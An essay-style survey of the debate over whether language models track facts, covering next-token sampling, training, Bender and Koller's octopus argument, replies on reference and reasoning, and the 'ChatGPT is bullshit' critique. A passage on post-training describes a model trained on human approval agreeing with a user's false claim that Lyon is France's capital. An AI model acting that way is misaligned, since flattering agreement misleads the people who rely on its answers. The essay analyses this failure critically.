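# Stochastic parrots, "bullshit" and whether language models track facts about the world

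## How language models produce text, and what is in dispute

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of a text. It generates new text by repeatedly choosing a piece according to those probabilities. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which run on language models, answer questions on almost any subject in fluent prose, and their false answers usually read as smoothly as their true ones.

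Philosophers, linguists and computer scientists disagree about whether language models track facts about the world. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, Gebru and colleagues described a language model as a "stochastic parrot", a system that joins pieces of language by their probabilities without reference to meaning. Other critics call the output "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, meaning speech produced with indifference to whether it is true. Their opponents reply that the output, including its errors, is too orderly to explain unless the models hold information about the world.

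### From a prompt to a sentence

Given the prompt "The capital of France is", a language model first splits the text into tokens, the units it operates on. A token may be a whole word or part of one, and each of these five words would probably be one token. The network turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every token's vector with information from the tokens before it, so by the last layer the vector at "is" includes information from "capital" and "France". The network uses that final vector to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) goes through the same steps with "Mike Trout plays for the", where a baseball fan would expect "Angels" and a language model would give it a high probability.

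For the French prompt, the probabilities might be 0.92 for "Paris", 0.02 for "a", 0.01 for "located" and 0.01 for "Lyon", with the remaining 0.04 spread over the rest of the vocabulary (these figures are invented). The program then picks one token. It could always take the most probable, but chat systems often sample, drawing at random in proportion to the probabilities, so about one draw in 100 would give "Lyon". A setting called the temperature, *T*, changes the odds by raising every probability to the power 1/*T* and rescaling the results to sum to one. At *T* = 1 the odds of "Paris" over "Lyon" stay at 92 to 1. At *T* = 2 they fall to about 10 to 1, and at *T* = 0.5 they rise to about 8,500 to 1.

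The program then adds the chosen token to the prompt and runs the network again on the longer text, perhaps getting a full stop. It repeats this until the answer is complete. The procedure does not require a separate step in which the program compares the sentence with the facts.

A confident false statement by a language model is usually called a hallucination. The one draw in a hundred that gives "Lyon" would count, but a more instructive case is a prompt that asks for the mayor of a small French village in 1931. The network may give a percent or two to each of many plausible surnames, and whichever one the program draws, the sentence will be fluent and almost certainly false. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, a philosophical preprint, expects such failures to be common for obscure sources, recent events and fine-grained quantities, and rarer where a large and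 stable body of text covers the subject. Hallucinations have become less common, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for an international review of the evidence on AI. The critics who speak of bullshit reject the word "hallucination" because a person who hallucinates misperceives something, whereas a language model produces its false sentences by the same procedure as its true ones.

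### Where the probabilities come from

Training sets the probabilities, and it has two stages. In the first, pretraining, the developers run the network over a very large body of text, often trillions of words from websites, books and articles, along with computer code. At each position the network assigns probabilities to the next token, and an algorithm adjusts the network's internal weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. The usual penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gave to the actual token. If the text continues with "Paris" and the network gave it 0.92, the penalty is about 0.08; had the network given it 0.01, the penalty would be about 4.6. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

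$$P(t_1,\ldots,t_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(t_i\mid t_1,\ldots,t_{i-1})$$

Adding up the penalties over a text therefore gives the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to all of it.

This formula has no term for truth. If a novel places the French government in Lyon, training on that passage raises the probability of "Lyon", just as training on other passages raises the probability of "Paris".

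What comes out of pretraining is a base model, which Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe as a completion engine, good at continuing text plausibly and unreliable at following instructions. Asked "What is the capital of France?", a base model might well continue with "What is the capital of Spain?", because lists of quiz questions look like that. Developers turn it into a chatbot by post-training. They usually begin with further training on example prompts and good responses, and then adjust the model according to how well its own answers do. There are two main ways to score those answers:

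- **Human ratings.** People rank different answers to the same prompt, and the algorithm makes answers of the kind they preferred more probable. The developers want the ratings to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers.
- **Checked answers.** A program compares the model's result with a known solution, runs the code that the model wrote against tests, or passes a proof to a proof checker. The model earns a reward when the result passes.

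Ratings and checkers would agree on the capital of France, since any rater knows the answer. They can disagree when raters cannot easily tell right from wrong and prefer a confident, well-written mistake to a hesitant correct answer. Reynolds argues that what a reward is based on matters more than how much post-training a model has had, because ratings reward approval, which follows the facts only as far as raters have checked them, while a checker rewards meeting a criterion set independently of approval. However, a checker covers only some subjects, its tests may be incomplete, and it normally stops running when training ends.

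Improvements in capability increasingly come from post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news report on the same international review. Many recent models also learn in post-training to write a "reasoning trace", a passage of intermediate steps, before the final answer. They still produce both the trace and the answer one token at a time.

Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a language model merely predicts tokens, so facts can play no part in what it does. This inference overlooks post-training and mistakes the objective that shaped a system for a complete description of what the system does. Levinstein and Herrmann make a similar point with an investor who cares only about profit but still has beliefs about companies, because accurate beliefs are how she makes her profit. A capacity to separate true from false might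 likewise help a network predict text, but the training objective doesn't settle the matter. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that accuracy brings little or no advantage in some settings, and they conclude that whether language models have beliefs is largely an empirical question.

### What it means to track a fact

A thermometer's reading goes up and down with the temperature of the room, and had the room been five degrees colder, the reading would have been lower. In general, a system tracks a fact when its states or outputs vary with that fact and would have differed had the fact been different. The "would have" matters. A broken thermometer stuck at 20 degrees, in a room that happens to be at 20 degrees, shows the right number and tracks nothing. (Robert Nozick built an account of knowledge on conditions of this sort in 1981. Reynolds uses "truth-tracking" more loosely, for any patterned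 support for getting things right.)

A language model tracks the capital of France, at least in a weak sense. If the French government had settled in Lyon centuries ago, the people who write atlases, encyclopaedias and newspapers would have written "Lyon" where they now write "Paris", and a model trained on their text would almost certainly have named Lyon as the capital. But the same is true of a printed atlas, and of a program that stores billions of sentences and prints whichever one best matches a prompt. Even a system that only copies text tracks the capital in this sense, because the people who wrote the text had tracked it already.

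Weak tracking has two limits. The first is that it depends on whether the writers were responding to the facts. If they would have repeated a claim whatever the facts were, a system that copies their text does not track the facts either. Reynolds gives the example of dense propaganda, which can leave traces in a model as lasting as those of a scientific literature, although an audience's response or a party's discipline shaped it. The second limit is time. If France moved its capital tomorrow, the weights of a finished model would not change, whereas a thermometer responds to a cold night within minutes. A deployed system can make up for this by retrieval, in which a program fetches a current document and adds it to the prompt, but only for facts that the document covers.

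A critic can therefore accept that language models' output correlates with the facts, and even that it would have been different if the world had been different, so the dispute must be about more than correlation.

### Three separate claims

People who say that a language model "knows" that Paris is the capital of France may mean several things. They may mean that the model carries information about the world, in the sense that some state inside it varies reliably with the facts. They may mean that this information governs the model's output, so that changing the internal state would change the answer to match. Or they may mean that the model aims at truth, in that the purpose of its statements is in some sense to get things right.

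Carrying information is the least demanding of these, and an encyclopaedia does it. Levinstein and Herrmann quote the computer scientist Murray Shanahan, who is happy to say that a language model "stores" or "contains" knowledge as an encyclopaedia does, but regards "Wikipedia knew that Burundi was south of Rwanda" as a figure of speech. Millière and Buckner make a distinction found in many theories of representation, between information that is merely present in a system and information that the system uses. An observer might be able to read a fact off a network's internal activity even though that activity plays no role in producing the output.

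A case from Reynolds shows how a system can carry information without either of the other two properties. A thermometer is connected to a monitor that compares its readings with a separate standard. The thermometer drifts and the monitor raises a correct alert, but everyone ignores it. The device as a whole now carries the information that its reading is wrong, but the display keeps showing the wrong number because the alert has no effect on it. Nobody would say the device aims to get the temperature right. Similarly, some pattern of activity in a language model might differ reliably between true and false sentences about capitals, while the model's answer follows whatever the user seems to want. If a user asking about the capital of France writes "I'm fairly sure it's Lyon", the model might agree after much training on human approval.

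A person can also aim at truth while failing to use the information they have. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine an uncle whose stock tips are always wrong. A relative who reverses every tip will forecast very well, so the tips contain plenty of information about the market. The uncle doesn't use that information, because he buys shares based on his own unreversed forecasts, though he presumably wants to be right.

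The parrot critics deny that a language model carries information about the world in any sense beyond weak tracking. They think it has information about linguistic forms and how they combine, but no model of the world that could govern its text. They separately deny that it has any intention to communicate, which would also rule out an aim at truth. The bullshit critique depends only on the claim that the model doesn't aim at truth. A human bullshitter may know a great deal and be right most of the time, but he would have said the same thing had it been false, provided it sounded as good. So evidence that models carry rich information about the world could seriously weaken the parrot critique without undermining the bullshit critique. People also disagree about what would count as an aim at truth in a machine. It might require something like human concern, or it might be enough that training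 selected the model's internal states for their accuracy.

### Two explanations of the same answer

Suppose a model completes the prompt "The capital of France is" with "Paris". On the text-statistics explanation, it does so only because of how often words and phrases occur together, and "Paris" follows that phrase in many documents. This is close to Bender's description of these systems in *Stochastic Parrots*, a later post about the phrase, as models of which bits of words tend to co-occur in their input. On the fact-encoding explanation, training has encoded facts about the world in the network, including that Paris is the capital of France, and the network uses that encoding to produce the answer.

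Both explanations predict correct answers to familiar questions, so such answers cannot decide between them. Their predictions differ when common wording favours a wrong answer. "Sydney" probably appears near "Australia" far more often than "Canberra" does. A model that relied only on association should tend to answer Sydney when a question about the Australian capital is worded in a way that strengthens that association, while a model that encoded the fact should still answer Canberra. Unfamiliar combinations of familiar facts offer another test. Hardly anyone has written down whether the capital of France is north of the capital of Mongolia (it is, by about one degree of latitude), so there is little text to copy, but a network that encodes where the two cities are could work it out. If a network does encode facts, altering one should also change related answers consistently. For example,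 if Lyon replaced Paris as the French capital inside the network, the river running through the capital should become the Rhône.

Both explanations can be stretched until no evidence could count against them. Everything a network learned in pretraining came from text, so if "the statistics of text" covers any structure a network might extract from its corpus, the text-statistics explanation is true by definition. Reynolds raises the same worry about hypotheses based on the information available to a system, which can fit any result after the fact unless someone specifies in advance what counts as that information. The text-statistics explanation is a real rival only if it is limited to the co-occurrence of words and phrases. Defenders of encoded facts can likewise make their explanation untestable by blaming every failure on some unrelated obstacle in the task. Millière and Buckner accept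 that such obstacles can hide a real competence, so they ask for tests with new material, tight controls and some examination of the mechanism inside the network.

Both explanations may also apply to the same model. A network could complete "Curiosity killed the" with "cat" using only word patterns in English, yet rely on an internal encoding of geography to answer a question about Mongolia.

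## The stochastic parrot position: text without meaning

The phrase "stochastic parrot" dates from 2021, but the argument behind it appeared a year earlier in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), a paper by the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. Researchers had started to write that BERT, a language model from Google, understood how sentences relate to each other and could recall facts. Bender and Koller gave a reason to doubt this, which they meant to apply to any model that learns only from text, however large.

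### Form, intent and meaning

Fluent speakers rarely notice the difference between form and meaning, because they take in both at once. Form is the observable side of language: marks on a page, bytes in a file, movements of the mouth. A communicative intent is what a speaker wants to get across by producing a form, and it usually concerns something outside language, such as a window that the speaker would like someone to close. Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between the two. Bender (2023), in *ChatGP-why*, a lecture that goes through the paper, writes it as

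$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

where *E* is the set of expressions and *I* the set of communicative intents, so *M* is a set of pairs (*e*, *i*). One pair might join "It's cold in here" to the wish for a closed window, and another might join the same words to a plain report about the temperature. A further relation, *C* ⊆ *E* × *S*, links each expression to its standing meaning, the part that stays the same from one occasion to the next. Understanding an expression means recovering the intent *i* from the expression *e* and its context.

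Training text contains only expressions, not the intents paired with them. Someone who has seen only the left-hand column of a two-column table cannot fill in the right-hand column, even if the left-hand column has trillions of entries. Bender and Koller conclude that a system with access only to form cannot learn meaning.

Bender points out that children learn meaning from more than form. Studies of language acquisition suggest that hearing a language on television or radio isn't enough to learn it. When a child and a parent attend to the same dog, each aware that the other is attending to it, the child can guess what the parent means by "dog" and find out whether the guess was right. Children's vocabularies tend to grow faster when this joint attention is more successful. Once people have learned a language this way, they can use it to talk about things that are out of sight.

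### The octopus that taps a cable

Bender and Koller illustrate the argument with a thought experiment. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. O, a highly intelligent octopus, taps the cable. It has never seen either island and knows no English, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns and eventually can predict how B will respond to A. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

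O can handle small talk. When A remarks on a pretty sunset, O can reply that it looks like a lava lamp, because B used to say such things. When A explains how to build a coconut catapult, O replies with praise that would suit almost any announcement. Then a bear attacks A, who has only a stick and asks what to do. O doesn't know what bears or sticks are, so it can't work out useful advice. For the lecture, Bender took replies from a demonstration of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. In one, the sender claimed that the bear was chasing them. Another read, "You're not going to get away with this!"

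Bender argues that O never learned to communicate, and that any meaning A found in the earlier messages came from A making sense of them, as any human listener does.

The bear example is weaker evidence than it looks. A current chatbot asked the same question will give sensible advice, presumably in part because the web contains plenty of advice about bears, while the cable carried none. If more text is enough to produce a good answer, then O failed for lack of text, and its lack of contact with bears was not decisive. Bender and Koller can still say that the chatbot doesn't understand its own advice, but they can no longer cite bad advice as evidence for this.

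In 2023 Bender offered another thought experiment that doesn't depend on bad answers. She asked whether you could learn Thai alone in the National Library of Thailand, with unlimited time but with every picture and every word in another language removed. An illustrated encyclopaedia wouldn't help without its pictures. You could learn from a Thai translation of a novel you know well, but only by using your knowledge of the novel. According to Bender, every strategy that works brings in outside information.

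### What the 2021 paper added

Bender's co-authors on *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* were Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who signed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". Most of the paper concerns the harms of making language models larger. BERT had 340 million parameters (the adjustable weights of the network), and within about two years Google's Switch-C had 1.57 trillion. Bender and colleagues cite an estimate that developing one earlier model, including an automated search for the best design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about five tonnes a year for the average person. They argue that the people most exposed to climate change, such as those in the Maldives, are among the least likely to get a language model for their language.

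"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argues that a bigger collection of web text is not more representative, because it overrepresents younger people and people in developed countries, and filtering tends to keep the dominant views. A collection can also become too large to document. The paper recommends budgeting for documentation at the start and collecting only as much text as the budget covers.

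Bender and colleagues introduce the term "stochastic parrot" when they discuss the harms of machine-written text. They deny that such text is grounded in communicative intent, a model of the world, or a model of the reader's state of mind. They define a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, according to probabilities of how they combine, "but without any reference to meaning". *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025), an interview with Bender, quotes the definition in full. The practical worry is that readers assume somebody vouches for fluent text, when there may be no such person if a language model wrote it.

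The phrase "any model of the world" has caused the most trouble, since it sounds like a claim about what is inside the network. In *🎯🦜*, a sentence-by-sentence commentary on the passage, the artist and writer Eryk Salvaggio (2026) instead reads it as a claim that the text is based on the ways people talk, with all their biases and gaps, rather than on the state of the world. He thinks that letting a chatbot look up live train times changes little about meaning, because the train's position reaches the model as more text. That may be right about meaning, but it is much less convincing about tracking facts, because a late train would change the chatbot's answer.

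Salvaggio finds it hardest to accept the claim that the text involves no model of the reader's state of mind. Developers tune their models on human ratings, so the industry calibrates the text to an imagined reader. He still doubts that the model itself imagines anyone.

### What Bender and Mitchell now mean by it

In the 2025 interview, Bender says that the verb "to parrot", meaning to repeat without understanding, explains the metaphor better than the bird does, since parrots undoubtedly have inner lives. "Stochastic" means random according to a probability distribution, so the repetition is not verbatim, which answers the complaint that language models write new sentences. She also recalls that she and her co-authors felt they were on thin ice, because in late 2020 people mostly used language models as parts of other systems, for example to choose between possible transcriptions of a recording,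 and seldom used them to generate text.

She adds that a model is always working out a likely next word, and that if the result is true, "that's by chance". This is wrong in the ordinary sense of "chance", because a model that names the right capital for nearly every country isn't doing so by luck. It tracks the capitals, at least in the weak sense. Her remark makes more sense as a description of the procedure, in which no step selects a word for being true. Read that way, it is about whether the model aims at truth, and a high score on a geography test would not refute it.

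Bender's more recent interviews focus on readers. In El País' *Emily Bender y Alex Hanna* (2026), she says that people reading a text automatically ask what its author was trying to convey, and do the same with text that has no author. In El Español's *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026), she blames part of the illusion on design choices, such as chatbots that say "I" and the moving dots that suggest somebody is typing. These claims about human psychology and product design could all be true even if the system had a detailed internal map of the world.

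Mitchell published her own explanation of parroting in 2026. She uses the term to describe how a language model learns to predict text, associating each piece of text with numerical information about the sequences in which it tends to occur. When prompted, the model parrots small spans of text, choosing them by how probable they are after what came before. Mitchell applies this to language models, not to the larger "AI systems" that companies build around them.

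The strength of this claim depends on how long the spans are. If they are long, the claim is substantial, and researchers could check it by searching the training data for them. If a span can be a single word, then nearly everyone who writes English is parroting in this sense, because they use only words they have come across before. In that case, what matters is how the model chooses the next word, which the phrase "numerical information about sequences" leaves open. That information might be little more than a record of which words occur together, or it might include a good deal about what the words describe.

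### Several claims under one name

People who agree that language models are stochastic parrots may agree on very little else. Some mean that the models replay or chain together stored sequences. This is roughly true of an n-gram model, the standard kind for decades, which estimates the probability of a word *w* by counting how often it followed the previous *n* − 1 words:

$$P(w\mid v_1,\ldots,v_{n-1})=\frac{\mathrm{count}(v_1\ldots v_{n-1}\,w)}{\mathrm{count}(v_1\ldots v_{n-1})}$$

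Borchmann (2025), in *Language Models Model Language*, uses the sentences "Anna likes cats" and "Lily loves dogs" to show the limits of this method. A model with *n* = 2 that has seen only these sentences gives "Anna loves dogs" a probability of zero, because "loves" never came after "Anna". A neural network trained on ordinary text will have similar vectors for "likes" and "loves", so it can give the new sentence a reasonable probability.

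On the replay reading, a model should have little to offer when the wording is new, but current models plainly have more to offer than that. One can call any language model a chain of stored transitions by treating everything in its context window (the text it can take in at once) as a single state. But a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²³ sequences of just five tokens, and a few trillion words of training text could supply counts for only a minute fraction of them, so the network has to compute the probabilities in some other way. Bender and colleagues were aware of the difference, since their paper describes the move from n-grams to neural networks. Their point was that both kinds of model learn by predicting strings.

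A more serious claim is that models recombine text without abstraction, relying on surface cues where a person would use a general rule. This claim is also empirical, since it predicts that a model will do well on questions that look familiar and fail when surface details change but the underlying problem stays the same. There was good evidence for it in 2019. Bender's lecture cites a study by Niven and Kao in which BERT did well on a test of arguments by exploiting accidental patterns in the test, and one by McCoy and colleagues in which it relied on overlapping words to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Such a model could easily classify "The teacher thanked the nurse" as following from "The teacher was thanked by the nurse."

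Bender and Koller predicted that no pure language model could correctly complete "Three plus five equals". GPT-3, which OpenAI described the same year, could add two-digit numbers after pretraining alone. The failed prediction shows that learning from form alone doesn't rule out abstraction. It doesn't show that models abstract everywhere, since a model could easily have a general method for sums but only word associations for medieval history.

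Two people could agree about every output and every number inside a language model and still disagree about whether its words refer to anything, because they hold different theories of reference. The claim that the words refer to nothing leads to a prediction only when combined with a second claim, that a system without reference must fail at some task. In the octopus thought experiment, the second claim is that the octopus could not help someone fend off a bear.

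Whether language models have communicative intent is partly an empirical question. If an intent is an internal state that represents some effect on the reader and guides the choice of words to produce it, researchers could look for such a state, and training on human ratings might well create one. If an intent also requires a being that wants something, no test of outputs will settle the question, and it becomes part of the wider dispute about belief and assertion.

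Two other claims sometimes go by the same name. The first is that a model cannot revise what it holds, because its weights stay fixed after training. As a prediction about the model's answers, this is wrong, because a document in the prompt can change them for the rest of the conversation, though not in the next one. The second is that nobody can hold a model to account for what it writes. Progress in engineering could not refute this, because people and institutions decide who is accountable for a statement. But it is not evidence about what the model encodes, just as a library's lack of legal liability is not evidence about its books.

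### What the octopus could still know

Even if the octopus argument is sound and O never learns what "coconut" refers to, O might still have a lot of information about the islands.

Suppose A often writes about walks on A's island. The tall palm is 300 paces from the spring, the wreck is 400 from the palm, and the spring is 500 from the wreck. From many reports like these, O could learn the pattern such numbers follow, which is plane geometry, without having a name for it. Then A asks how far the palm is from the point halfway between the spring and the wreck. Nobody has sent that number through the cable, but O can work out that it is 250 paces, because the three places form a right-angled triangle. If a storm had moved the wreck before A measured the distances, A's figures would have been different, and so would O's answer.

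O could not distinguish the island from its mirror image using the distances alone. It could not recognize the wreck if it swam past, and it could not tell that the numbers were distances rather than something else with the same structure.

The argument from the table's two columns therefore proves less than it seems to. Bender and Koller are right that a list of expressions doesn't state which intent goes with each. But people chose those expressions to suit what they were talking about, so the way the expressions are arranged depends on the world. A learner that captures this arrangement has captured something about the world, which would be enough for a model to carry information. Experiments are needed to find out whether real networks pick up structure like this, and the thought experiment cannot rule it out.

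The Thai library thought experiment has a similar gap. A patient reader might notice that the symbols at the foot of the pages follow a regular sequence, work out the numerals, and then identify dates and prices. Bender could fairly reply that the reader already knows how to count and is matching the pattern in the books to one she knows. A network that starts from nothing has no such pattern to match. It might encode the structure of the number system perfectly but have nothing to connect that structure to counting. That would be a failure of reference or understanding, but the network would still contain the information about the numbers.

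### Two replies about reference

Some philosophers and cognitive scientists reject even the weaker conclusion, that the words of a text-trained model lack reference or meaning.

The philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen start from how people's words come to refer. In an example from Saul Kripke, many people know Peano only as the man who discovered the basic axioms of arithmetic. Richard Dedekind actually discovered them, but these people still refer to Giuseppe Peano when they use his name, because they got it from a community whose use of it goes back to him. A language model also gets its words from that community. The words in its training text have a history of use, so its word "Peano" might refer to Peano even though the model has never met him and may be wrong about him.

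Mandelkern and Linzen's reply works well against the assumption that reference requires contact with the thing referred to. Whether it covers language models depends on what joining the linguistic community requires. An actual parrot that squawks "Peano" also got the word from people, but few would say that it refers to a mathematician. If the difference is that a human speaker intends to use the name as others do, then the dispute is again about communicative intent. The argument also does little to show whether models track facts. Someone whose beliefs about Peano are all false can still refer to him, so a model's words could refer even if the model got everything wrong.

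Steven Piantadosi, a cognitive scientist, and Felix Hill, an AI researcher, hold that a concept's meaning comes mostly from how it connects to other concepts and which inferences it supports. Borchmann repeats two of their examples, "perpetual motion machine" and "king of San Francisco", which people understand although neither refers to anything. A language model could learn many connections between concepts from text.

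The examples count against a theory on which meaning is always a link to an object. Bender and Koller instead link expressions to intents, and a speaker can intend to talk about a machine that could never exist, so their view survives the examples. The reply based on conceptual role also leaves out where a text came from, which matters for tracking facts. A sufficiently detailed atlas of an invented continent would give its place names roles just as rich as those of "Paris" and "Lyon". On this view, a model trained on that atlas would have meanings but no information about any real place.

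### Does the metaphor fit reasoning models?

In *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* (2026), the philosopher Hendrik Kempt and the computer scientist Alon Lavie think the parrot was an apt metaphor for earlier models but should now be dropped, because some models write a reasoning trace before they answer. If asked for 23 × 47, such a model might write that 23 × 40 is 920 and that 23 × 7 is 161, then add them to get 1,081. Each line becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next, so the model can use results that were not in the prompt, whereas a parrot doesn't gain information from its own utterances. The model can also sometimes detect a mistake and go back. They also cite a mathematical result by Merrill and Sabharwal that a Transformer (the usual design of language model) can solve a strictly larger class of problems when it writes intermediate steps than when it must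 answer at once.

They don't claim the models understand. They call the process "simulated reasoning" and count it as a real form of reasoning, but accept that it lacks grounding and common sense and can fail in ways human reasoning would not. So they give up the claim about recombination and keep something close to the claim about reference.

The case against the stochastic parrot position is strongest for models trained with rewards for checked answers, as in mathematics and coding, because these models have learned more than which words are likely to follow which. The intermediate steps a model writes are weaker evidence by themselves, because it could have copied the look of a worked solution.

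Bender would object to the vocabulary. In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, Bender and Inie (2026) list "reasoning" and "chain of thought" among the terms that make software sound human. They recall a 1976 warning by the computer scientist Drew McDermott that a programmer who names a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what needs to be shown. McDermott wrote that the programmer should instead call it "G0034" and see whether anyone can still be persuaded that it implements some part of understanding.

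That is a fair test, and the models don't obviously fail it. Even if we give the intermediate text a neutral name like G0034, the model still gets more problems right with it than without it, and changing a number in it will often change the answer. These facts don't establish human-like thought, which Kempt and Lavie don't claim, but they are hard to reconcile with the view that models stitch text together haphazardly.

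Kempt and Lavie also worry that the metaphor leads the public to underestimate these systems and their risks, while Bender and Inie worry that human-like language leads people to trust them too much. Both could be right about different readers, but neither worry is evidence about what the models encode.

### The reply that language is only text

Borchmann, a researcher at Snowflake, answers the parrot critics very differently. He accepts that language models learn from text and its frequencies, but denies there is anything else to learn. He takes this view from the Polish linguist Witold Mańczak (1924–2016), who defined language as everything that people say and write, and considered frequency of use the main force shaping it. On this view, a grammatical rule is a frequent pattern, an exception is a rare one, and errors that become frequent enough turn into rules.

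Mańczak also held that linguists should prove an analysis by synthesis, much as chemists show that water consists of hydrogen and oxygen by making it from them. Borchmann thinks language models have passed that test, unlike the theories behind the parrot critique. He argues that to use "justice" correctly, a model needs only to master the word's connections to "fairness", "law", "crime" and thousands of others. He considers it irrelevant whether that amounts to human understanding, just as nobody asks whether a calculator understands addition.

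Mańczak compared words to mathematical statements. Most words can be defined through others, but some must have a meaning that speakers take as given, or the definitions would be circular. This leaves a gap even in his account, because Bender can ask where a language model gets the meanings of the words taken as given. Borchmann replies that the right test is whether the model has mastered the relations within its text, not whether it has access to an outside world.

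This is a reasonable defence of language models as models of language, but it doesn't support the idea that they track facts. A model that perfectly matched the frequencies in its training text would write that Sydney is the capital of Australia about as often as people do in the same context.

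## The bullshit position: text without regard for truth

A critic who calls a language model's output bullshit thinks that truth plays no part in why the model produces its sentences. The critic can still grant that the model names the right capital for nearly every country. The best-known case for this view is *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), by Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, three philosophers at the University of Glasgow. They took the word "bullshit" from an essay that Harry Frankfurt first published in 1986.

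### Frankfurt's liar and bullshitter

A liar has to pay attention to the truth. An employee who falsely claims to have been ill on Tuesday needs to remember where he was, and his story has to fit whatever else his employer might find out. Frankfurt, in a passage quoted by Gorrieri (2024) in *Is ChatGPT Full of Bullshit?*, describes lying as a kind of craft because the liar must fit a particular falsehood in among other beliefs. A bullshitter pays no attention to the facts, so he doesn't have to work around them. Fisher (2024) gives the example of a politician who tells a town that its people make it wonderful. He has no idea whether this is true (the town may owe everything to its natural resources), and he doesn't mind whether the residents believe it, as long as they think he is sincere.

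Frankfurt's first example is an anecdote about Ludwig Wittgenstein. His friend Fania Pascal, who was in a nursing home after having her tonsils out, told him she felt "just like a dog that has been run over". Wittgenstein replied in disgust that she didn't know what such a dog feels like. Frankfurt takes this odd response to a figure of speech seriously for the sake of argument. Pascal wasn't lying, since she had no knowledge of injured dogs to conceal. On this reading, Wittgenstein was offended because she wasn't trying to get it right.

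Frankfurt adds that a bullshitter always deceives people about one thing, his own purpose: "in a certain way he misrepresents what he is up to". This is true of the politician, who wants the town to think he is reporting an opinion when he is really collecting votes. It fits Pascal badly, because she can hardly have wanted to mislead Wittgenstein about how much she knew about dogs. So Frankfurt's essay contains a weaker notion of bullshit, which requires only indifference to truth, and a stronger one, which also requires deception about the speaker's purpose.

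Frankfurt (1988), in *On Bullshit*, also asks whether any statement could count as bullshit if the speaker were in the right state of mind, or whether the statement itself must have certain features. The answer matters for language models because people disagree about whether they have states of mind. The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that bullshit can't depend only on the speaker's attitude. In the case that Inside Higher Ed quotes, an honest person reads some bullshit, believes it and repeats it, and so utters bullshit without any disregard for truth. Frankfurt answered that her statement is still bullshit because the person who first made it didn't care whether it was true.

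If a claim's origin determines whether it is bullshit, the word does not apply to everything a language model writes. "The capital of France is Paris" would not be bullshit, because the people who wrote the atlases and encyclopaedias cared whether it was true. The word could still apply to a surname that a model invents for the mayor of a small village, since no such author supplied it.

### Soft and hard bullshit

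Hicks and colleagues define bullshit as any utterance whose speaker is indifferent to whether it is true, and they distinguish two kinds. Hard bullshit is intended to mislead the audience about the speaker's agenda, as when a student who hasn't done the reading tries to sound as though he has. Soft bullshit lacks that intention. Their example is a cigarette advertisement suggesting that smokers are as brave as cowboys. The advertisers don't pretend to believe this, and nobody expects them to.

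In "ChatGPT is bullshit", Hicks, Humphries and Slater are confident that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit, and they argue for this by cases. If ChatGPT has no intentions, it doesn't intend to convey truths, and they count this as indifference to truth. If it does have intentions, those intentions must suit its design, and OpenAI designed it to write text that people can't tell from human writing. It would then be aiming to convince, and accuracy would matter only as far as it helped with that, so ChatGPT would still be indifferent to truth.

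The first half of this argument is incomplete. Hicks and colleagues notice that a rock has no intentions either, and reply that ChatGPT, unlike a rock or a book, produces text by itself and appears to perform speech acts. But the same is true of a talking bathroom scale. When it says "You weigh 71 kilograms", it produces a sentence that may be true or false, without intending to convey a truth. By the reasoning above, an accurate scale would be a soft bullshitter, which is absurd. The obvious reason to exclude the scale is that its makers designed it to get people's weight right. That is a good answer, but it means that a lack of intentions isn't what makes something a bullshitter, and that the argument depends on design in the first case as well as in the second.

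Hicks and colleagues also consider whether the bullshitter is the person using the program. A student who hands in an essay by ChatGPT wants the marker to believe it and doesn't much care whether it is true. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), a post on a linguistics blog, suggests the phrase "Frankfurtian bullshit by proxy" for chatbots, which also suits this student. The student could have bullshitted with a pen too, but Hicks and colleagues think ChatGPT is more than a tool here because it comes up with the content. They settle on calling it a "bullshit machine", which leaves open whether it has a mind.

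### What chatbots are for

The case for hard bullshit is more ambitious because it requires something like an intention to deceive. Hicks and colleagues derive this from ChatGPT's function. Training resembles artificial selection, in which breeders keep the animals with the traits they want, and many philosophers of mind think this kind of selection can give a state a purpose. Hicks and colleagues argue that if training gave ChatGPT a purpose, it was to imitate human speech and so pass for an ordinary conversational partner. That would deceive readers about what they are dealing with.

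They support this with Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. They think we will predict ChatGPT badly if we assume that it wants to tell us the truth, and much better if we assume that it wants to seem like a person. They admit that this depends on disputed views about the mind, but say that even without those views, there is an attempt to deceive the reader somewhere in the process.

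Gorrieri reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that the model has intentions. On her account, a bullshitter must disregard truth, hide that disregard, and have an ulterior motive. She attributes the motive to OpenAI, which built the chatbot to keep users in the chat.

The claim of deception is the weakest part of both accounts. Commercial chatbots usually say they are AI systems when asked, and many display a notice that they can make mistakes. Gorrieri could reply that this notice discloses little, because it appears beside every answer and doesn't help the reader find the bad ones. A fluent "I think" may also suggest a person with opinions, despite the notice, but a misleading style doesn't amount to an intention to mislead.

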